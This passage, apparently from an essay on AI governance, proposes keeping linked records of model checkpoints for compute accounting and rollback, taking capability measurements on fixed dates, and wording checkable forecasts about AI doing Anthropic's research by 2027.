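The parent field links the checkpoints into a family tree. If a model starts behaving badly, engineers can follow the tree back to the last good version. Lawyers can add up the training along a branch to get the cumulative compute figure required by the European and American rules, and anyone calculating generation times can use the dates of first use. A company producing a checkpoint every five hours would add about 1,750 lines a year, and software could write them automatically. Keeping the weights takes more space than keeping these records. A model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of checkpoints would fill about 3,500 terabytes. The company could keep the weights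 of only the checkpoints it had deployed, tested or used for research.

The developer would take measurements on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter. Each time, it would run the same tests on the most capable checkpoint its staff could use, whether or not that checkpoint had a public name, and record the share of research done by AI and the latest generation times. Fixed dates would stop the developer from choosing a flattering moment, although it could still hold back a strong checkpoint until the next day. Outside evaluators could make this harder by picking some of the dates at random.

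Forecasts could draw on the same record. Consider the claim "The next generation of Claude will do most of Anthropic's AI research." Two people could agree with it while expecting that generation a year apart, and they might never settle whether an update counted. A version that people can check would be:

> On 31 December 2027, AI will be completing more than half of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, by the definition the company used for its figure of 26 percent for August 2026. The probability of this is 80 percent. The forecast is void if neither Anthropic nor an outside evaluator publishes a comparable figure by 31 March 2028.

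The 80 percent is only an example. The new wording covers internal models, and the answer doesn't depend on how many models Anthropic releases in 2027. Its weak point is that Anthropic controls both the definition and most of the data. A forecaster who distrusts company figures could also predict the highest score on Epoch AI's index on the same date. Outsiders can calculate that score, but only for models they can test.
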